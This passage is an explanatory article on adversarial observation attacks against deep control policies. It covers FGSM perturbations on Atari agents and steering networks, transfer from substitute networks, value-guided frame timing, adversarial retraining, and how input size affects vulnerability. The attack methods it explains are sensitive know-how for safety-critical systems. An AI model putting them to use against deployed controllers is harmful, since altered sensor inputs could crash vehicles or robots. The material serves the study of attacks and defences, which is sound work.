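# Observation attacks on deep control policies in safety-critical systems

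## What is a deep control policy, and what is an attack on its observations?

A deep control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions for a machine, such as a steering angle for a car or a movement for a robot arm. An observation attack deliberately changes those readings while the machine runs, causing the network to output a wrong action. Two research groups showed in 2017 that such attacks work on networks that play Atari video games. Engineers use the same kind of network in cars and robots, where a wrong action can hurt somebody.

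Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The example of a car that steers from camera frames can explain nearly all of it.

### The steering car

The chip maker NVIDIA built such a car in 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes its network, which had about 250,000 weights (numbers adjusted during training). The network received frames from a single forward-facing camera and output a steering command. Nobody programmed it to find lane markings or road edges. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

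The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, including the car's position in its lane, its heading, its speed and where the road bends. The *observation* is the sensor data about that state, here a camera frame. The *action* is the network's output, here the steering command. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, written *a* = π(*o*), and it is a deep policy when a neural network computes it. Some policies output a single action, while others output a probability distribution over actions, from which the machine samples one.

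Researchers often treat state and observation as the same thing. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) explicitly use the camera image, speed and steering angle as a good enough substitute for the state in simple lane following. This does no harm on a quiet road. But an observation attack works by making the observation inconsistent with the state, so the two need separate names.

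The car also operates in a *closed loop*, meaning that each action changes what the policy observes next. NVIDIA's simulator reproduces this loop using video that a human driver recorded. It passes the first frame to the network, then feeds the network's steering command into a model of the car's motion to get the car's new position. It shifts the next frame to look as it would from that position, passes it to the network, and repeats the process. If the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. An open-loop test lacks this feedback. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a set of recorded drives from the robotaxi company Waymo, has an open-loop score that measures how closely a network's proposed path matches paths that human raters scored beforehand. The network's output does not affect the next frame.

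Engineers train policies in two main ways. In *imitation*, the network copies a human. Bojarski's group collected about 72 hours of driving, kept the frames where the driver stayed in a lane, and trained the network to reduce the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. Good drivers rarely drift, so the recordings held few examples of recovery. The group therefore added artificially shifted and rotated views, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries actions without being told which are correct and receives a number called the *reward* after each one. Training adjusts the weights to favour actions that lead to more reward later. Kendall and colleagues did this on a real two-seat electric car. The reward was forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over. Their best version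 followed a 250-metre private road after 11 training runs, about 15 minutes of driving.

The *return* is the total reward over one run:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1 and forward speed as the reward, the return is the distance the car covers before someone has to intervene. A policy trained by imitation receives no reward during training, but an evaluator can still score it by its return. Most studies of observation attacks report the damage as a fall in return.

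The action can be a path for the car to follow instead of a steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes later versions of the NVIDIA system in which the network output a path and a separate controller did the steering. Both designs are forms of *end-to-end driving*, in which one jointly trained network goes from sensor data to a path or to the controls.

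### What "high-dimensional" means

A policy's input is a list of numbers, and the input's dimension is the length of that list. A robot arm with six joints gives six angles. According to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), three numbers are enough for a car that only has to keep its distance from the one in front: its own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the gap between them.

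The same survey describes two versions of lane keeping. In one, researchers give the policy two numbers, the car's true sideways position and its angle in the lane. In the other, they give it the image from a front camera. One such network, in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), is close in design to NVIDIA's and takes an image of 200 by 66 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 39,600 numbers. Both versions output a single steering angle.

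The Atari policies are of similar size. The networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) took in the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A vehicle with several cameras takes in far more. Waymo's recordings come from eight cameras around the car. The figures for Tesla are second-hand. They come from *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, third-party notes on a 2025 talk by the company's vice-president Ashok Elluswamy. The notes list seven cameras of five megapixels each, or 35 million pixels at any instant. At 36 frames a second, 30 seconds of history comes to nearly 38 billion pixels, which the system groups into patches of 25. The notes put the whole input at 2 billion such units and the output at two, the next steering and acceleration. That order of magnitude is believable,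 since the trade site Teslarati also reports billions of input units from Elluswamy's own account.

The definition of an observation attack does not require the observation to be high-dimensional. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, uses a simulated lunar lander whose policy takes 8 numbers and a simulated motorway whose policy takes 25. Both policies are open to the same kinds of attack as one that takes a camera image. Whether a policy with more inputs is easier to attack is a separate question.

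### What the attacker changes, and what stays the same

An observation attack targets a trained policy that is already in use. The attacker alters the policy's input, within some limit, but does not change its weights or the world around it. Suppose the policy is steering a car along a straight road, and an altered camera frame leads the network to output a right turn. The car leaves the lane because its steering system carries out that output.

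Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its standard mathematical form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and the probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. The SA-MDP adds an adversary ν, who replaces the true state *s* with a false reading ν(*s*), and a set *B*(*s*) of the false readings open to the adversary in that state. The two lines that matter are these:

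*a* ~ π( · | ν(*s*))

*s*′ ~ *p*( · | *s*, *a*)

The policy chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state depends on the true state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a wrong position reading and drives into a wall. The set *B*(*s*) limits which readings the adversary can substitute, because the problem would be trivial without a limit.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists five targets for attacks on learned controllers: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. For the steering car, they differ as follows.

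- With *poisoned training data*, the attacker gets at the recordings before or during training. The network ends up with bad weights and may then steer wrongly on perfectly honest frames.
- *Altered rewards* also do their damage during training. Had someone tampered with the speed signal in the experiment of Kendall and colleagues, the car would have learned the wrong behaviour. A policy that has stopped learning no longer uses the reward.
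- With *altered actions*, the frame is honest and the network's output is right, but the command changes on its way to the steering motor.
- An attack on the *environment* changes how the world responds, for instance by making the car heavier or the road slippery. The true next state is then different, which is why Zhang and colleagues keep this case apart from their own. An opponent who drives into the car's path belongs here as well.

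Some attacks are hard to classify. Wu and colleagues class as an observation attack a method that plants a trigger during training and shows it to the policy later. By the definition above, that is mainly a poisoning attack, since it needs altered weights to work. Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker might paint the road to confuse a lane-following policy. This counts as an observation attack even though paint changes the world, because the road's path and the tyres' grip stay the same and only the change in the picture matters to the drive. A real barrier across the lane would not count, since a car that swerves around it is behaving correctly.

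Ordinary sensor noise, such as rain on the lens or grain in a dark image, does not depend on the network's weights. An attacker looks for the most harmful error within the allowed limit. The usual model of imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, gives each misreading a fixed probability, and Zhang and colleagues point out that fixed probabilities cannot describe an attacker who deliberately picks the worst case. The difference also matters in practice. When attacking policies on the game Pong in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) needed far smaller changes when they calculated them than when they drew them at random.

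### The size of a perturbation

The *perturbation* η is the change that the attacker adds to the observation, so that the network receives *x* + η in place of *x*. Its permitted size usually goes by the letter ε. There are three common ways to measure it, which mathematicians call norms:

- the largest change to any single number, ‖η‖∞ = max |η*ᵢ*|
- the overall energy, ‖η‖₂ = √(Σ η*ᵢ*²), strictly the square root of the energy
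- the total change, ‖η‖₁ = Σ |η*ᵢ*|

Depending on the choice of measure, the same ε can allow a change too faint to notice across the whole image or a few conspicuous dots. Take the stack of 28,224 game pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and set ε at 0.001. Under the first measure, the attacker may shift every pixel by 0.001, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues set comparable limits for the other two measures by calculating the size of that same uniform shift under each. The energy measure gives 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168, and the total gives 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28. Under the limit on the total, the attacker can instead turn about 28 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

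Anyone comparing two studies by their ε therefore has to check which norm and scale each one uses. When the input is low-dimensional, such as a speed, a gap and an angle, the same ε may be trivial for one quantity and enormous for another. The size of a change under these norms is also a poor guide to whether a person would find it suspicious. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a very large amount, but most drivers would not find it suspicious.

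### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack the attacker has the network's weights. This allows a direct calculation of how the output responds to each input number. The simplest method is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*)

*J* is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss, and the method moves each value by the full ε in that direction. In a game or on a road, no right answer is given in advance, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy is good at its task, treated the action it ranks highest as correct, and pushed the output away from that action.

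In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks the target's weights. The attacker can train a substitute network on the same task, calculate the perturbation on the substitute and use it against the target. If that succeeds, the perturbation *transfers*. Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knows the target's design and training algorithm but not the random numbers from which its training started, and another who does not know the algorithm either. Even the second attacker has access to the training environment, which is easy to assume for a game but a strong assumption for a commercial car whose fleet data are private. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another approach, in which the attacker is itself a policy, a second network that learns by reinforcement which perturbations to add and does not use the target's weights.

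### When a system is safety-critical

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Mohan and colleagues list robotics, intelligent transportation and industrial automation among the fields that use learned controllers in such systems. The same network can be safety-critical in one use and not in another. In NVIDIA's simulation, software moved the virtual car back to its lane whenever the policy let it drift more than a metre off centre. Kendall and colleagues used a real vehicle, but kept a safety driver at the controls and ended any run in which the speed passed 10 km/h. On a motorway with nobody supervising, the same steering error could put the car into traffic in the next lane.

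## What did Huang et al. and Kos and Song show in 2017?

Both groups showed that a small, calculated change to the screen image can make a trained game-playing network lose. Huang and colleagues tested four Atari games and released their results in February 2017. Kos and Song worked independently and published in May. They studied one game more closely, asking how often an attacker has to interfere and whether further training protects the network.

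Computer-vision researchers had known about such changes since 2013, but mainly in networks that classify images. Huang and colleagues had a reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to policies. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, while a policy trained by reinforcement gathers its own examples as it plays, and even its random starting weights influence which situations it meets. Two policies for the same game could therefore rely on different features of the screen. Some training algorithms might have produced resistant policies, and a perturbation calculated on one network might have failed on another.

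### How the fast gradient sign method works

Both groups used FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had devised for image classifiers. The derivation starts from a linear function, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the output changes by *w*₁η₁ + *w*₂η₂ + … + *w*ₙηₙ. Suppose that no single η*ᵢ* may be larger than ε in either direction. Each term is then greatest when η*ᵢ* has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, so the best perturbation is

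η = ε · sign(*w*)

and it raises the output by ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|). With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the attacker shifts the inputs by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the output rises by 0.35. No other change within the limit does better. The sum has one term for every input number, which is why the dimension of the input matters.

A neural network is not linear, but a straight-line approximation often describes it well close to a given input. For the loss *J* this gives

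*J*(*x* + η) ≈ *J*(*x*) + η · ∇ₓ*J*

The gradient ∇ₓ*J* takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*). The attacker computes the gradient by running backpropagation, the calculation engineers use to train the network, all the way back to the pixels. One pass per frame is enough.

This speed reduces accuracy, because the step can miss a more harmful direction if the network's response curves within a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the curvature is usually mild, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They first tried the formula on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the formula is exact. With an ε of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, for which the formula is only approximate, misread 89.4% of altered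 digits at the same ε.

### Applying it to a policy

Game frames come without labels, so both groups used the policy's own preferred action as the right answer. If *a** is the action to which the policy gives the highest probability on the honest frame, the loss is

*J* = −log π(*a** | *x*)

A policy that gives its preferred action a probability of 0.63 has a loss of 0.46. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 0.30, the loss rises to 1.20, and another action may well have become more probable.

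This works directly for policies that output probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead outputs one *Q-value* per action, an estimate of the discounted return from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Slight pixel changes usually don't affect this choice, which switches abruptly when another action's Q-value becomes the highest. A loss based on the choice itself would therefore have a gradient of zero for almost every input, so FGSM couldn't use it to determine how to change the pixels.

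Huang and colleagues got around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

*p*(*a*) = *e*^*Q*(*a*) / Σ*_b* *e*^*Q*(*b*)

For three actions with Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, this conversion gives probabilities of about 63%, 23% and 14%. The probabilities change smoothly as the pixels change, which gives a usable gradient. The group used the conversion only to calculate the perturbation. During play, the DQN policy still took the action with the highest Q-value.

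### A different perturbation for each limit

The formula with the sign function is the best linear attack when the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel. Huang and colleagues also worked out the best perturbation under limits on the overall energy and on the total change. With *d* for the number of input values, the three perturbations are:

- largest change (ℓ∞): η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*)
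- overall energy (ℓ₂): η = ε√*d* · ∇ₓ*J* / ‖∇ₓ*J*‖₂
- total change (ℓ₁): rank the pixels by the size of their gradient, then push the highest-ranked ones to black or white until the changes add up to ε*d*

Under the ℓ∞ limit, every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount, however little it affects the loss. Under the energy limit, each pixel changes in proportion to its influence on the loss. Under the limit on the total change, a unit of change counts the same at every pixel, so the attacker starts with the pixel that has the steepest gradient and moves to the next only when that pixel reaches the end of the brightness range.

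### What happened in the four games

Huang and colleagues used three algorithms to train policies for each of the four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN learns Q-values. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how much one update can change them. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the game in parallel and trains a policy together with a second output that estimates how well the game is going.

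For each combination of game and algorithm, Huang et al. trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, though only one policy met this threshold for Seaquest with A3C. Each reported result is the average undiscounted return over ten runs.

The attacks lowered the return in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases the ℓ∞ attack with an ε of 0.001 cut it by half or more. At equal ε, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount lowered the return the most.

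Rounding to 8 bits removes a shift of 0.001, because the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit image lie about 0.004 apart. Huang and colleagues state that after this conversion the altered frames are indistinguishable from the originals. An attacker therefore cannot deliver the perturbation by changing the scene in front of a camera or by tampering with an 8-bit video stream. They would have to add it after the image has been digitised, while the software holds the pixels as more precise numbers on their way into the network. Someone with that much access to a car's computer could probably alter the steering command directly. The experiment is good evidence of how sensitive the networks are, but weak evidence that an outsider could exploit them at ε = 0.001.

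The few-pixel attack avoids this problem because a pixel changed from black to white survives any rounding, but a person can see the change. The group's example comes from Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. On the unaltered frame, a DQN policy chose a good move. FGSM under the ℓ₁ limit then added a second, "fake" ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point. The formula picks out the pixels with the most influence on the loss, without any information about balls. In this frame, those pixels formed a ball in a place that called for a different move. The policy had correctly learned to follow the ball, and the perturbation exploited that behavior.

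### Were some training algorithms safer?

DQN policies were the most fragile in these experiments, especially under the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. TRPO and A3C policies were more robust, though the attacks also reduced their performance. This ranking was tentative because the experiments used at most three policies per combination of algorithm and game, and later work does not support it as a general rule.

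He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, used FGSM to attack Breakout policies trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and one newer algorithm. All four kept between 8% and 10% of their normal score, so DQN did no worse than the rest. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, altered a few pixels per frame and found that on Space Invaders, a policy trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, lost its score faster than a DQN policy. These studies used different attacks and limits, so they do not refute the 2017 measurements, but they make it unwise to choose a training algorithm for its supposed resistance to attack.

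### Transfer to networks the attacker has never seen

Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on one policy transfer to another policy for the same game. Perturbations computed with the target's own weights lowered the return most, those from a substitute policy trained with the same algorithm lowered it less, and those from a substitute trained with a different algorithm lowered it least. Even the perturbations from a different algorithm's policy lowered the return substantially in most games, particularly at larger ε.

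The few-pixel perturbations transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, those calculated on a network trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those calculated on the target itself. The fake ball suggests that this is because any network that has learned Pong has to respond to something that looks like a ball, while the effect of a faint pattern spread over the whole screen depends on the details of one network's weights.

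He and colleagues also saw a strong but reduced effect on Breakout. A DQN policy that normally scored about 356 fell to 34 under FGSM with access to its weights, and to 118, a loss of two thirds, when the perturbations came from a substitute.

The experiment of Huang and colleagues was easier for the attacker than the word "black-box" suggests. Whatever their training algorithm, all the policies used the same network design, with two layers of image filters followed by a layer of 256 units. Substitutes and targets also shared a simulator and received frames processed in the same way. The results show that perturbations made on a substitute still work on a target with different starting weights or a different training algorithm. They do not show how well perturbations transfer to a network with a different design or one trained on different data.

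### Kos and Song: calculated changes against random noise

Kos and Song trained an A3C policy on Pong, with each frame reduced to 42 by 42 grey pixels, until it played perfectly over a number of games. They then compared the effects of disturbing every frame with FGSM, at an ε of 0.001 or 0.005, and with random noise, which brightened each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum β.

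Noise with a β of 0.02 or less hardly affected the policy's play, but a β of 0.05 or more severely damaged it. FGSM succeeded with an ε of 0.001, a twentieth of the noise level that the policy could tolerate. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Random shifts largely cancel out inside the network, while FGSM sets the sign of every shift so that the effects add up.

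The comparison is imperfect because this noise only brightens the image, while FGSM also darkens it. This difference is unlikely to change the conclusion, given the size of the gap. The gap means that good performance on noisy images is not evidence of resistance to an attack.

### How often the attacker has to interfere

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. An attacker who can interfere less often has an easier task and is harder to notice, so Kos and Song tried three ways to reduce the attacker's effort, all with an ε of 0.001.

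They first perturbed every tenth frame, which did little harm. A single wrong move in Pong shifts the paddle slightly, and the policy then has nine unperturbed frames to correct it.

Next they calculated a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on all the frames in between. This was as effective as calculating a new one for every frame, probably because successive frames of a game look much alike. Reusing perturbations cuts the attacker's gradient calculations by nine tenths and removes the need to finish a calculation before the next frame arrives.

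The third method used A3C's *value function* to decide which frames to perturb. A3C trains this function alongside the policy to estimate from the current frame how much reward is still to come. In Pong, a high value means that the policy is close to winning a point. Kos and Song calculated the value from the unaltered frame and added the perturbation only when the value exceeded 1.4, which took about 120 injections per game on average. Blindly perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 but did far less damage, so the outcome depended on which frames were altered.

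To perturb only some frames, the attacker still has to monitor all of them, and needs a value function as well as the policy's weights. Kos and Song took the value function from the network under attack. They chose the threshold of 1.4 for one policy in one game, and it has no meaning outside that setting. Later researchers developed the idea of timing the perturbations much further.

### Does retraining help?

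Kos and Song also kept training the policy while perturbing every frame with either noise (β of 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε of 0.001 or 0.005). Once it was playing well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Retraining made the policy more resistant to perturbations, provided that those used in retraining were strong enough. The policy also became more resistant to perturbations larger or smaller than the ones used in retraining. Retraining on FGSM perturbations seemed to work somewhat better than retraining on noise, but Kos and Song call these results preliminary.

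They also looked at how retraining had changed the policy. They moved away from a single frame in two directions, one along the FGSM perturbation and the other random but at right angles to it. At each point on the resulting plane, they sampled the policy's action seven times and coloured the point by the most common one. The map consisted of many small patches, so a slight shift in the image could change the chosen action. After retraining, the map looked no smoother and perhaps even more fragmented.

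Some of the map's apparent fragmentation could have come from duplicate actions, because Pong's six actions have only three effects: up, down and nothing. Kos and Song merged the duplicates and redrew the map, but it remained fragmented.

This finding and the improved scores can both be true. The map covers one frame and two directions out of 1,764, and a changed action loses no points when the ball is far from the paddle. Some of the patches may also come from the sampling, since seven draws from a policy that gives two actions nearly equal probability will sometimes favour one and sometimes the other. The map is therefore weak evidence about how the policy behaves over a whole game, but it gives a reason to doubt that retraining had removed the underlying sensitivity.

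Kos and Song warned that a retrained policy might still be vulnerable to attacks that search for a perturbation step by step, although such attacks were much slower. He et al. later found the same pattern with their own attack, in which a second network learns to produce sequences of perturbations. FGSM had minimal impact on policies trained on perturbed observations, but the learned attack still lowered their scores, so resistance to FGSM alone is weak evidence that a policy can resist a determined attacker.

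### How far the results reach

FGSM was a weak attack even by the standards of 2017. Huang and colleagues accepted its somewhat lower success rate because it took little compute. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that the attack's loss lowers the probability of the best action but does not determine which action replaces it. The replacement may be nearly as good, and in Pong it may even duplicate the original move, in which case the attack has no effect.

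Pattanaik and colleagues aimed for the worst action instead. Their attack raises the probability of the action *a_w* with the lowest Q-value, by minimising

*J* = −log π(*a_w* | *x*)

It also tries several step lengths along the gradient and keeps the one that leads to the least valuable action, whereas FGSM takes a single step without checking the result. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, this attack lowered the return more than FGSM did. A much cruder method, which drew random noise several times and kept the most harmful draw, also outperformed FGSM. These tasks have only a handful of input numbers, and random search would be much less competitive on inputs with thousands of pixels. But the result for the targeted loss follows from its design, and it implies that the drops in return measured in 2017 understate what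 a better attack could have done to the same policies.

Both studies tested a narrow range of policies. Huang and colleagues tested at most 36 networks, all of one design, and Kos and Song tested one algorithm on one game. Mohan and colleagues credit Huang's group with the first systematic demonstration, but add that later groups have used their own code, limits and measures, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. The basic finding has held up across many games and algorithms, but the size of the damage depends heavily on the set-up.

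All of these experiments also took place in games, where the worst outcome was a lost point. The attacker could edit each number in the network's input directly, without having to account for a lens, changing light or a moving camera. Huang and colleagues based their remark about painted roads on other researchers' work with physical objects and did not test it.

Later attacks on games have needed less access to the policy and have made changes other than faint noise. Qu and colleagues could see only a policy's inputs and action probabilities, and they used whole-number pixel values. They changed a single pixel in about 6 of 535 frames and cut a DQN policy's Breakout score from 224 to 13.7. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an image-generating model to replace frames with realistic ones that showed a different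 situation. Their attack cut a DQN policy's Pong score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, and also defeated policies with defences built to withstand small perturbations.

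## Why do images and other large sensor inputs make a policy easier to mislead?

A network that takes in thousands of numbers adds up thousands of small contributions, so an attacker who nudges every number in the right direction can change the output a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014, after others had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting, and it fits much of what researchers measured in 2017. One later explanation is that images contain far more numbers than they have ways of varying. Another is that networks pick up faint patterns in images that predict well but are easy to reverse. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, though Ezgi Korkmaz has run several studies on game-playing policies.

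### Small changes that add up

In the derivation of FGSM, the best perturbation to a linear function's input raises its output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this rise as ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average absolute weight.

Take the Atari input of 28,224 numbers, an ε of 0.001, and weights that are all either 0.05 or −0.05. If the attacker matches the sign of every shift to its weight, the output rises by

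0.001 × 0.05 × 28,224 ≈ 1.41

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only

0.001 × 0.05 × √28,224 = 0.0084

The aligned shift changes the output √28,224, or 168, times as much as the random one. Suppose the output is one action's Q-value minus another's, and the first action leads by 1.0. The aligned shift reverses the ranking, while the random one barely changes the lead. This is why random noise had so little effect in Kos and Song's 2017 experiments. Their frames had 1,764 pixels, which gives a ratio of 42, and their calculated perturbations worked at a twentieth of the noise level that the policy tolerated.

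Goodfellow and colleagues found the same cancellation when they trained on noise. A network trained on digits with random noise added still misread 86.2% of digits altered by FGSM, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM perturbations.

The worked example is an idealised linear case, and it is also the most favourable one for the attacker. In general the ratio is

Σ|*wᵢ*| / √(Σ*wᵢ*²)

which reaches √*n* only when all the weights have the same size. If just 100 pixels matter, and matter equally, the ratio is 10 however large the image is.

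Real networks are not linear, but many are made of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces a network passes through as an image changes, and found more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. It refutes a strict version, in which the original and altered images lie on the same piece. But a network with many pieces can still be nearly linear between the two images, and the attacker only needs the slope at the original image to be a good guide to how the output changes at the altered one.

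Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They used several training methods to train networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Across all of these methods, the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly. Gradient size is therefore a good guide to vulnerability in practice, at least for small perturbations of small photographs.

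### How vulnerability grows with the size of the input

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the original argument, which treats the average weight *m* as fixed. Engineers start training from random weights, and they make these smaller when a neuron has more inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out on their way through the network. The typical size is proportional to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. For a single neuron connected to every pixel, the aligned shift is then

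ε × *d* × 1/√*d* = ε√*d*

and it grows with the square root of the input size instead of the input size itself. In the Atari example, the weights would be about 0.006 instead of 0.05. The aligned shift would be 0.168 and the random one 0.001, so the ratio between them would still be 168.

Their theorem extends this result to deep networks with ordinary or convolutional layers (layers of image filters), almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. At initialisation, before any training, the damage that the gradient predicts grows as √*d*. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples *d* and so doubles the damage. The proof needs several assumptions:

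- The weights are random with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. They are uncorrelated within a neuron and independent between layers.
- Each neuron passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and half of them are blocked regardless of the weights.
- Every pixel is connected to the output in the same pattern, which is nearly true of convolutional networks.

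The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcuts let signals skip layers.

Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the result still holds afterwards. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. The gradients still grew as √*d* after training, and vulnerability rose with them. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size, as expected, because copied pixels add no information.

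Training on strongly perturbed images weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. Prolonged ordinary training slightly improved accuracy on new images but made the networks much more vulnerable.

The linear argument also applies when an attacker can change only some of the inputs, such as those from one sensor out of several. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, attacked an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, changing only a random subset in each attack. When the change to each input was limited to ε, success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the fraction of inputs the attacker could change. An attacker with a tenth of the inputs therefore needs about ten times the ε for the same success, as a linear model would predict. At the values of ε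 they tested, success fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs. These results are averages over random subsets, and an attacker who can choose which inputs to change may do better.

### Larger photographs

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge an image. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, started from high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten image generators had made a picture. They trained separate networks for each task and size, using four network designs and four training methods, three of which included a defence, for a total of 192 networks.

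They then searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool each network, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough for 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food, 15 on seeds and more than 20 on the generator task. The table converts their figures into a typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and into the overall ℓ₂ size of the perturbation.

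| Task | Change per value, 64 px | Change per value, 400 px | ℓ₂ size, 64 px | ℓ₂ size, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per value fell on every task, which made the perturbation harder to see, but its overall size rose because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Whether a large image is easier to attack therefore depends on the measure. Change per value seems the better measure if the attacker needs to avoid notice.

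The √*d* rule predicts a 6.25-fold fall in the change per value, but in these networks the fall was 2.4- to 4.7-fold. Most of them had trained on perturbed images, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found to weaken the dependence on *d*. Results for undefended networks varied widely. For ResNet-50, a common design, the mean squared change fell about 8-fold on the food task and about 130-fold on the generator task. The direction of the effect is well supported, but √*d* is not a reliable way to calculate how much riskier a higher-resolution camera would be.

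Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, but one candidate is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which two classes of points lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. They proved that, for any model, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Even a very accurate model therefore has errors close to most points, because in many dimensions a small region can be near almost every other point.

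Later theorems of this kind apply to any classifier, but they require the images of each class to be spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. When they put their estimates into one of the theorems, the lower bound on the probability of attack was negative, and therefore uninformative. The estimates are rough because they depend on flipped, rotated and filtered copies of a much smaller set of pictures, but they are a good reason to doubt that geometry alone makes attacks on real images inevitable.

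### More pixels than ways to vary

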